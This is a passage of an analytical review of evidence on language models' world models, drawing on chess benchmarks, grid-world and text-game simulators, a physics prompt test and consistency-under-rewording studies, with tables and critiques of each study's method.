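State prediction probably helped more with the Rubik's Cube than with household tasks because a transformer trained only on cube solutions has no other source of information about how a turn moves the colours. On the small cube, it solved almost nothing without colour pretraining. Microwaves and apples appear many times in a general language model's training data. State prediction should help most when a model lacks knowledge that its task requires, which is more likely with an unfamiliar puzzle than with a household chore.

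## Reasoning models on boards and maps

As with the walker on a line, a reasoning model can write down a chess position as it goes, which may make its answers more consistent without improving the board in its activations. The same short chess game in two notations shows how much work the writing can save:

| Notation | Text |
|---|---|
| Move list | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6 |
| Written position | r1bqkbnr/1pp2ppp/p1p5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 5 |

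The position is written in a format called FEN, which describes the board row by row from the top. Lowercase letters are black pieces, capitals are white pieces, and numbers stand for runs of empty squares. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that FEN is precise but leaves out the game's history, while a move list has to be replayed to find where the pieces are.

Nothing guards Black's pawn on e5. To work this out from the move list, a reader has to notice that a knight reached c6 and guarded the pawn, that White's bishop captured this knight two moves later, and that the black pawn now on c6 doesn't guard e5. A reader can see it from the written position without knowing any of that history. A reasoning model can turn the move list into written positions one move at a time.

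Results on a chess test therefore depend heavily on whether the model receives the current position and how much it may write before it answers.

### Playing with the board in view

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On every turn, a model could retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves, so it never had to track the position.

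The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other 29 models won 0.7%. Failures to follow the instructions, such as repeatedly choosing an invalid action, ended 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the other models' games. GPT-4o had no such failures but still drew 90% of its games, because it rarely checkmated even a random opponent.

These results reflect skill at using an interface and planning a checkmate more than the ability to represent a board. The two groups of models also differ in age, size and training. Comparing one model at two levels of reasoning effort removes these differences. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its turns at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort, where a blunder is a move that cuts the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

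A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, allows more comparisons of this kind and includes models released up to November 2026. The models receive the position and the earlier moves. The table shows how often each model's first attempt at a move was legal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Model | Released | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91.2% (54) | 100.0% (22) |
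| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 90.1% (30) | 96.2% (17) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 72.5% (68) | 89.7% (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 97.5% (68) | 99.7% (62) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 93.2% (8) | 99.7% (30) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 93.1% (20) | 97.2% (38) |

Reasoning helped in all six pairs. Even the small gain for GPT-5.2 matters over a whole game. If errors were independent, a model that makes legal moves 97.5% of the time would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt in 36% of games, while one at 99.7% would do so in 89%. But longer reasoning isn't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% at low effort and 96.8% at its highest setting.

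Among the latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.8% at medium effort, GPT-6 Astra 99.5% at high effort and Claude Fable 5.2 98.2% at high effort. Only GPT-6 Astra had played more than 13 games at the effort level listed.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that doesn't reason before answering, is also an exception on the leaderboard. It made legal moves 99.6% of the time over 118 games, compared with 47.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, from the same series. Evidently, a model can play legally in ordinary games without written reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct probably continues a game record much as it would any other text, which would work well as long as the game resembles those in its training data.

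### Positions that no game would reach

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested how much legal play depends on that resemblance, using 1,500 positions of three kinds. A third had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side and discarding any position found in the database. The rest had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Each model read the position in FEN and gave one move.

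The table shows the share of illegal moves in March 2026, with both models at their lowest reasoning setting.

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The models received the full board, so losing track of a game can't explain these failures. Pleiss and colleagues consider them the strongest sign in their data that the models haven't learned the rules in a general form, since the rules are the same in every position.

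That reading fits the overall pattern, but two things probably inflate the rates of illegal moves. Random placement may put the king in check far more often than ordinary play does, and a player in check has few legal moves. Invalid notation also accounts for part of Claude's rate. Over all 1,500 positions, 14.4% of Claude's answers were not valid chess notation and were counted as illegal, compared with 0.47% of Gemini's.

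The same study gives some of the best evidence on written reasoning because it ran GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort in autumn 2025. It measured average centipawn loss, the amount a move worsens the position in hundredths of a pawn, and scored illegal moves as 1,000. The figures for minimal effort are calculated from the paper's averages and percentages.

| Position | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Tokens used at moderate effort |
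|---|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 51 | 12 | 3,426 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 11,800 |
| Pieces placed at random | 846 | 299 | 16,953 |

Each illegal move carries a penalty of 1,000, so an average of 299 means that at most 30% of GPT-5's moves on the randomly placed boards were illegal, compared with at least 70% when it used minimal reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore greatly improved the model's use of the rules in the positions where memory could help least.

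Pleiss and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They calculate that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in common positions but only 3.8% in randomly placed ones. But they divide the total percentage improvement by the total number of tokens. Since no improvement can exceed 100%, this measure falls whenever a position takes more tokens to work out. The total improvements differ much less, at 77% for common positions, 85% after random moves and 65% for random placement.

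Their other conclusion is better supported. Even with moderate reasoning, GPT-5 did far worse on the strange boards than on familiar ones, although it wrote five times as much about the strange ones.

### Playing without the board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models can track a game. Thirteen models played in several modes with different rules. In "Bullet" games, a model sees the current position but must answer without any written reasoning. In "Blindfold" games, it gets only the moves so far, presented as a conversation, and has to work out the position before analysing it. A separate test of single moves used the same positions in every mode, and its blindfold version averaged 47 conversation turns.

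Most models played best when they could both see the board and reason. Nearly all played poorly in Bullet games. Four models could still play competently in Blindfold games: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking. For these four, being able to write seems to have mattered more than being shown the position. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet competed as non-reasoning models, so tracking a game without seeing the board doesn't depend on training to reason.

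"Competently" is a low standard here. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players. Most also received a list of legal moves, without which they couldn't play effectively. Such a list reveals much about where a player's own pieces are, even without a view of the board.

A more direct test is to ask the model for the position itself. As Walker and Lyons describe it, Cooper's PGN-to-FEN benchmark (2025) gives a language model a list of moves and requires the exact final position. *ChessQA* (2025) has a similar task in three lengths, but it provides a written starting position and tells the model to analyse the moves step by step. Harang and colleagues (2025) score a model's inferred position by comparing the legal continuations from that position with those from the true one, so a misplaced piece affects the score only to the extent that it changes which continuations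 are legal.

A correct answer to any of these would show that the model and its written notes together can track a game, but not where the tracking happened. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare answers with and without the notes, or probe the model's activations before it starts writing.

### Reconstructing a game from its final position

*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) reverses the task by giving a model a final position and asking it to work out what must have happened earlier, including which pieces disappeared. Some tasks ask for any legal game of an exact length that ends in the position. Others ask for the last few moves when only one sequence is possible, and proving that it is the only one requires ruling out every alternative.

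GPT-6 Astra, at high effort in October 2026, gave the required answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks after seeing models fail on them, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model does on such problems in general. The original screening is a fairer guide. Of 58 problems attempted twice without code, 11 (19%) were solved both times. The gain from code is also unreliable, because the attempts without code include those that Pricope used to select the tasks.

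One of the errors is a clear failure of coherence, because the model treated a pawn's position at one point in the game as if it held throughout. The model had to find a game of 45 single moves. It produced one of 47, with an argument that nothing shorter was possible because a pawn on g6 blocked the bishop's route. In the known solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there.

It is less clear that poor tracking explains most of the failures. Code can replay a game and track the board without error, yet the model still failed in 18 of the 24 attempts where it could use code. Searching through possible game histories and ruling them out is difficult even with an accurate board. Pricope suggests that training data contains few worked explanations of such problems, but hasn't measured this.

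### Questions about a grid world

Chess appears throughout the text that models learn from. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) also uses invented grid worlds with rooms, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. A program tracks the true state of each world, so it can check every answer. The main results cover 33 levels and 839 questions.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for some of the models. "Visible facts" are in the current observation, "earlier facts" require combining several observations, and "effects" means predicting what an action will do.

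| Model | All questions | Visible facts | Earlier facts | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1 | 34.9 | 39.0 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 7.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 20.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 6.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 |

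With reasoning on, the two Claude models misread fewer visible facts but were worse at predicting effects, and their overall error rates rose by half a percentage point. Comparing only GPT-4o with GPT-5.5 would make reasoning look much more effective than these results suggest. Most of the Claude models' advantage over GPT-4o must come from something other than the reasoning they write during the test. Better training is an obvious candidate, but they and GPT-4o come from different companies and generations, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

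In the effects category, GPT-5.5 was wrong about a quarter of the time, hardly less often than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model without reasoning, had a slightly lower error rate of 22.2%. Strong and weak models may fail about equally often here because they share a mistaken assumption. The harder levels contain notices that contradict what the model has observed. Models should trust their observations, but the researchers report that they consistently trust the notices. Some of the errors may therefore come from trusting the wrong evidence rather than from an inability to simulate the world.

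GPT-5.5's error rate also varied with how the world was presented. It was 1.1% for a list of objects, 3.1% for a drawing made of text characters, and 21.3% when the model got both formats along with earlier observations. These figures probably don't cover the same mix of questions. The overall error rate was 5.0%, so the combined format can account for only 10% to 19% of the answers.

In some cases, though, format alone clearly made the difference. On a task about rotated layouts, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero when the layout was presented as a drawing. o3-mini counted objects in drawings almost perfectly, while GPT models without reasoning were right only 13% to 25% of the time. So written reasoning can help a model extract facts from an awkward format, even though it didn't make the Claude models more accurate overall.

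### Coordinates missing from the written reasoning

The results described so far come from models' behaviour. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model as it reasoned about a maze. They fine-tuned BAGEL, an open model with 7 billion parameters that handles text and images, on written solutions. A special token replaced every coordinate in these solutions, so the text never stated the current position.

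The researchers then trained probes to recover the missing coordinates from the activations at these special tokens. For five-by-five mazes, the probes did no better than chance on a network with random weights, much better on the pretrained model, and almost perfectly after fine-tuning. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the final layers, as in some of the Othello and chess studies.

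This is good evidence that a model can represent a position that its written reasoning leaves out. Fine-tuning made the coordinates easier to read even though it never supplied them as labels. The model that left out coordinates also solved slightly more mazes than versions that wrote them down or drew the maze at each step. A written record apparently adds little in such a small world.

The experiment has some of the usual limits of probing, because the probes were non-linear and the researchers didn't report editing the represented position to see whether the next step changed. Before fine-tuning, BAGEL solved none of the benchmark's mazes, so the information the probes found in the pretrained model was evidently not enough to produce solutions. The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model learns to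 reason by trial and error.

A model can also write the state down incorrectly. In another of the paper's tasks, a model sees three views of a stack of cubes and answers a question about an unseen view. When Wu and colleagues checked the intermediate views that the model wrote as grids of characters, the share with the right shape fell to nearly zero on the larger stacks. When the model generated images instead, more than half had the right shape. On three tasks including this one, reinforcement learning improved both kinds of reasoning but didn't close the gap between them. Later steps that rely on a wrong written board can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the world.

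### Explanations and the moves they support

Written reasoning would be easier to study if it reliably showed how a model reached its answer. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested something close to this with chess endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move and explained it, and another model then tried to name the move from the position and the explanation. If the explanation contains the real considerations behind the move, it should still help the second model after every direct mention of the move is removed.

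The table shows how often two other models named the right move, using 50 puzzles.

| What the other model saw | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The explanations conveyed the move almost entirely by naming it. Part of the drop in the middle row comes from readers failing to give usable answers. Llama gave a usable answer in 88% of cases when the moves were left in and 44% when they were removed. But even among its usable answers, the share that were correct fell from about 77% to 17%.

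GPT-4.1-mini did better when reading its own explanations, recovering 38% to 40% of its moves on the full set of puzzles. This may only mean that it tends to choose the same move when it is given the same position again.

However, when Parfenova gave Qwen2.5 32B an explanation from an unrelated puzzle, the correct move dropped out of the model's top three more often for two of the three styles of explanation. Text can therefore change a model's preferences without describing how it made a decision. The result may not carry over to reasoning models, because GPT-4.1-mini isn't one and a short explanation of a move is different from the long working-out that a reasoning model writes beforehand. Still, it is risky to read a fluent account of a position as a record of the model's internal state.

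### Written steps, training and size

Written steps have the clearest effect of the three, because researchers can run the same model with and without them. On chess boards with randomly placed pieces, they cut GPT-5's illegal moves from at least 70% to at most 30%. In the grid worlds, turning reasoning on made little difference to Claude's overall accuracy. The gain seems to depend on whether the task has steps the model can carry out reliably in text.

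Comparing a model with reasoning turned on and off can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model has the same trained parameters in both settings. If training improved its internal representation of a board, both settings would benefit. Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect either, because they differ in more than their training method.

Chess-specific training can greatly improve a model without making it larger. *ChessArena* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chess text and games, then trained it with GRPO. When all models were given a list of legal moves, the trained model rose from near the bottom of the rankings to first among those that don't use extended reasoning. It also got better at identifying pieces and their legal moves, which the training hadn't specifically targeted. The researchers' description doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning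 from that of fine-tuning.

Size matters too, though the evidence is indirect. On the chess leaderboard, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made legal moves 91.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in the same month. This 28-point gap is larger than the 8 points GPT-5 gained from medium reasoning effort, but GPT-5 had little room left to improve. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how else the two models differ.

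Playing chess well doesn't require a very large model. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to an existing chess network. The combined system has about 4 billion parameters and an estimated rating of 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All of these chess tests measure whether moves are legal or good, and none directly measures whether a model gives the same answers for different move sequences that reach the same position. Such a test would be simple to add. For example, the openings 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 lead to the same board with the same legal replies. A model could answer questions about many such pairs, once with room to write out the position and once without. If its answers agreed only when it could write, the consistency would come from the written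 board. If training improved agreement even without writing, that would be a reason to look for a better representation in the activations.

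## Physical scenarios and consistency under rewording

Nobody has written down all the rules of a kitchen, as people have for chess, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about kitchens. To find out what a model has learned, researchers can use it as a simulator. They describe a situation and an action, ask for the result, and check the answer against the actual environment, which is usually a text game whose program keeps track of every object.

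Suppose a cup stands in a sink and someone turns on the tap. The direct effect is that the tap is on. The cup also fills with water because of where it is standing. In a one-step test, the model is given the true situation before each prediction, while in a many-step test it has to continue from its own last answer. If it wrongly predicts that the cup stays empty and the next action is to pour the cup into a pot, it will predict that the pot stays empty too, even if it handles pouring perfectly.

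### GPT-4 as a text game

The cup example comes from *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 one-step tests on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 received a list of all the objects and their properties, then an action, and had to output the new state.

When something should have changed, GPT-4 predicted the complete result correctly at most 59.9% of the time. When asked about each kind of change separately, it got up to 77.1% of direct effects right but only 49.7% of environmental changes, like the cup filling. It had particular trouble with properties that require arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it also tended to miss environmental changes that it could predict on their own, so some of its errors came from failing to use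 knowledge it had.

Most of the prompts included the game's rules. Without them, GPT-4's best score on environmental changes fell from 49.7% to 24.4%, so much of its success came from reading the rules rather than from an implicit world model. Four of the researchers scored 80% on a sample from five games on which GPT-4 did especially badly. They had chosen the sample so that GPT-4 would get about half right, so the comparison shows that people can do the task but not how much better than GPT-4 they are on average.

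### Why errors compound

If a simulator is right with probability p at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that n steps are all right is pⁿ. GPT-4's best score was 59.9% per step, from which Wang and colleagues calculate a chance of 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%, that ten steps are all right. At 99% per step, ten steps would all be right 90% of the time and fifty steps 61% of the time.

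In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far such errors spread in practice. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict the next state using records of an agent acting in text environments, and prompted general models to do the same. The table shows how often the predicted state was exactly right. The last column applies the formula to the fine-tuned model.

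| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Ten fine-tuned steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 35.1% | 67.1% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 99% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 13.1% | 49.4% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 87% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 9.2% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 3% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 46.1% | 65.9% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 10% |

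A prediction had to match the environment's text exactly, so a model could predict the right outcome and still be marked wrong for its wording. Giving GPT-5 three examples raised its score on science experiments from 13.1% to 49.4%. The examples can't have taught it much science, so they presumably helped by showing how the game's replies are worded. The table is therefore poor evidence that a small fine-tuned model has a better world model of kitchens than GPT-5.

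### Replaying a simulated episode

A better test ignores the wording. Li and colleagues let an agent carry out a whole task inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions ÷ the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment

GPT-5, for example, completed 91.0% of household tasks in the real environment. The actions it had chosen in the simulation succeeded 86.7% of the time, for a ratio of 95%. The fine-tuned Qwen model's ratio, averaged over seven agents, was 96% for household tasks, 91% for science and 92% for text adventures. In the web shop, the ratio averaged 67% and was usually below 80%.

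The 92% for text adventures is far above the 3% in the table, so most one-step errors there must have been harmless. A simulator can describe a room in the wrong words, or misplace an object the task doesn't involve, without affecting the outcome. The formula gives the chance of an episode with no errors, which most tasks don't require.

The ratio can also hide errors, because it compares only success rates, not what the simulator described along the way. GPT-4o-mini completed every simulated text adventure, but only 69.4% of its action sequences worked in the real game. The simulator evidently allowed some actions that the game doesn't, or declared success too early.

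In the web shop, the simulator has to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results instead, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%, so most of the gap came from not knowing the shop's stock. I would not count this as incoherence, since someone who understood perfectly how shops work still wouldn't know what a particular shop sells.

### Size, data and variety

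How much data and how many parameters a model needed depended on the environment. In the three structured environments, one-step accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of what larger ones did. In the web shop, accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes. In a fifth environment, which imitates software tools, it was still rising at 160,000 examples. Larger models did clearly better in these last two environments. Parameters seem to matter most when a world contains many separate facts, though Li and colleagues measured this by one-step accuracy, not by replaying episodes.

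They also tested whether varied behaviour in the training data helps, as varied routes did for the Manhattan models. They trained one simulator on 4,000 episodes by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes by each of four agents. In the science environment, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, rose from 0.49 with the first simulator to 0.81 with the second. Among the three other agents outside the training data, the ratio rose for one, stayed the same for another and fell for the third, so the evidence that variety helps is weaker here than it was for taxi routes.

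Like *Qwen-AgentWorld*, these fine-tuned simulators are explicit world models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, reports that their predictions consistently improve when they are trained to reason in writing. It also reports that reinforcement learning that rewards the reasoning steps is largely unexplored.

For general models, *CivWorldBench* (2026) is more informative. It uses a game engine to check models' predictions about future events, hidden facts and the effects of interventions in worlds with several competing players. It concludes that current language models extrapolate trends competently but are weak at simulating causes and effects. Models' accuracy on observable outcomes also concealed errors about intermediate states, much as high next-move accuracy concealed errors in board games.

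In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Most models did worse on average with this option than without it, except for the GPT-5 family. Because the copy was exact, the difficulty was in deciding when to use it and how to interpret the results.

### Forces without the word "force"

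Physics offers a different kind of test because a single law determines many answers. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues found that what a transformer learned from orbits did not transfer to predicting forces. In an appendix, they tested whether o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, would apply Newton's law of gravitation to five simulated solar systems without being told to.

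For each system, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and stated that the sun was at the origin. Ten randomly chosen positions came with a number labelled "outcome", and the model had to supply the numbers for the rest. Each number was the strength of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't mention forces.

The problem in the published prompt can be solved in a few steps of arithmetic. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome is about 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728.3. Their product is about 0.0212, which should be the same at every position because the masses don't change within a system. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212 ÷ 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

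Most of the models' predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also searched for a formula behind each model's predictions. They didn't recover Newton's law for any model, though the formulas they found were simpler than those for the orbit-trained transformer.

This is evidence that the three models didn't reliably recognise an inverse-square law in a list of numbers. It doesn't show that they didn't know the law, since the researchers didn't test a version in which the outcomes were labelled as forces. The format may also have hurt their performance. In the published example, the force changes by only about a tenth between the first and last positions, so drawing straight lines between the known values should give reasonable estimates without any physics. If models did badly on systems like that one, they may have had trouble producing 450 numbers, regardless of what they knew about gravity.

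The formula search also had little data, because five solar systems contain only five combinations of masses. Vafa and colleagues describe the experiment as small-scale, explaining that they couldn't fine-tune these models and that their full inductive bias probe would have been expensive to run. Nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer models, though it would be cheap to run. A repeat would be more useful if one version of the prompt named the force and another asked for a formula instead of 450 values.

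### The same action, simulated again

A model can also contradict itself when nothing has changed. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) used a language model to simulate an iPhone so they could test other models as assistants. A file specifies each app's state and what each action does. For instance, connecting a colleague's earphones changes both the connected device and where a podcast plays.

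To choose a simulator, the researchers ran the same actions repeatedly in 55 scenarios, for 275 runs in total. They measured how often repeated runs gave identical results, and how often the same type of action changed the same set of properties.

| Model | Identical result | Same properties changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.3% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 97.0% |

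The models nearly always identified which facts an action affects. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter attribute the lower scores in the first column to small variations in coordinates and in the wording of feedback. Only giving the same place different coordinates is an inconsistency, but the published figures don't separate the two kinds of variation.

Small differences in these rates add up over several actions. If the rates applied independently to each action, a sequence of ten would come out identical about half the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17% of the time for GPT-5. Repeatability also doesn't imply correctness, since a simulator that always left the cup empty would score 100%.

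### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions with known answers. Its 544 questions, 316 of which include an image, are grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or pictures. For example, one question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and a related one asks for the colour of every vowel in another phrase.

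Eighteen models answered each question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. A single error matters a great deal. If five of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

(5/6) × (4/5) × (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/3

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score. The table shows some of the models, each at its highest reasoning effort.

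| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Newer models are much more consistent. On the strictest score, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 54.2%, GPT-6.1 Sol 79.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9%. Smaller models in the same generation usually do worse, though Gemini 4 Neon, at 85.8%, beat the more expensive Gemini 4 Carbon. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of parameter count or of reinforcement learning.

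The absolute error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their earlier test models had failed. People who answered one question from each family were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, but nobody measured how consistent people are across repeats and variants. Some of the models' failures were refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 4.4 points higher if its refusals had counted as correct.

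### Chance, perception and a wrong model of the situation

Inconsistent answers can have at least three causes, as the cup in the sink illustrates. If a model answers the same question "full" five times and "empty" once, the difference comes from random token sampling. If it answers correctly from a description but incorrectly from a photograph, it has probably misread the photograph. If it reads the description and reliably says that the cup stays empty, it may have a faulty model of what happens in sinks.

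The middle columns of the table help separate chance from stable errors. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the columns differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so its few failures are nearly all on questions it gets wrong every time. For GPT-6 Luna, they differ by 24.5 points, so chance plays a large part. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed. Always choosing the most likely token would remove much of the random variation without changing the model's understanding of the situation.

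Another language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting (23%). A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure for questions without images, and between 64% and 89% for questions with them. As in the grid-world tests, a model can fail because of how a situation is presented.

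Differences within a family are harder to interpret. If a missing ability caused most failures, a model that failed one question should tend to fail the related ones. This rarely happened, and most families with any failure had only one problem question. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that models usually have the ability but apply it unreliably. But the variants often have different correct answers, so getting one right and another wrong isn't a contradiction, and some variants are harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered it wrong 78 times out of 108, compared with 11 out of 324 for the other three questions combined. A strict test of rewording would keep the situation and the correct answer fixed.

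In 8% of wrong answers, the language model solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the details it was given. These are the best candidates for errors caused by a faulty model of the situation, since the answers fit a coherent situation other than the one described. In 42 cases, mostly from small models, the written steps reached the right answer but the model then gave a different one, which looks more like poor use of a correct result.

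More reasoning helps with some of these causes and hardly at all with others. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the strictest score by an average of 18.7 percentage points on questions about tracking objects through a series of moves and 13.8 points on everyday physics, but only 1.9 points on counting objects in images. The first two averages rest on only six and four families. The results fit the idea that writing out its reasoning helps a model keep track of a situation once it has the facts, but can't correct facts it misread in the picture.

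## Is incoherence temporary? The arguments on each side

Newer language models contradict themselves less often than older ones, but that doesn't settle whether more parameters, data and training of the current kind would remove the remaining contradictions. Some people expect the contradictions to last because of what training rewards and how a transformer computes. Others expect them to disappear, citing a theorem about capable agents and signs that large models come to represent things in similar ways.

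### What the training objective rewards

The argument from the training objective has four steps:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for the probabilities it gives to the next token.
2. Many different states allow the same next tokens.
3. The difference between such states rarely matters, so a model that ignores it loses little.
4. A larger model can therefore keep reducing its loss by adding local rules, without ever combining them into one account of the world.

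Different states can allow many of the same move sequences. Vafa and colleagues give an example from cumulative Connect-4 of two boards with the same legal next moves. Four moves can be enough to tell the boards apart, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

The walker on a line shows how little a model's average loss can rise when it ignores a difference between positions. Suppose a model doesn't distinguish position 2 from position 3, which are equally likely, and the walker then steps left. The walker is now either at 1, where the probability of another "left" is zero, or at 2, where it is a third, so the model's best prediction is a sixth. Its expected loss on the next token is about 0.13 higher than that of a model that tracks the position, whose loss is about 0.90. If this situation arises at one token in 10,000, the average loss over all tokens rises by only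 0.000013.

That is tiny but not zero. Since exact next-token prediction implies full recovery of the automaton, a model with the lowest possible loss would have to make every such distinction. The argument is therefore about what finite training achieves, which depends on the data. If the same moments made up one token in 100, the error would add a hundred times as much to the loss, which is probably part of why transformers learned the map of Manhattan from random walks but not from shortest paths. Other objectives, such as next-latent prediction, also give these distinctions more weight.

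The last step of this argument is the weakest. One of the Manhattan models kept learning to tell apart intersections that have the same legal moves even after it was predicting legal moves almost perfectly, so the small remaining gains were evidently enough to drive this learning.

Networks can also find a general rule long after memorising their training data, which researchers call grokking. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems in an arithmetic that wraps round at 97. In one run, it learned the training problems in under 1,000 steps but couldn't solve the other half until about step 79,000. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network typically becomes simpler inside when this happens, rather than piling up local rules. They also argue that general mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in the same language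 model, so a model may have unified its knowledge of one subject but not another.

Nobody knows how often this happens in large language models. Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence that grokking takes exponentially more steps as the training data shrinks, and that language models memorise until the dataset is large enough relative to the model. If so, adding parameters without adding data could delay the change.

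### Good outputs from a fractured network

A model's answers could also become perfect while its internals stay disorganised. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The researchers took a network that draws a skull and trained a second network to draw the same skull. The second network had the same layout but started with random parameters, and they trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters to reduce a loss.

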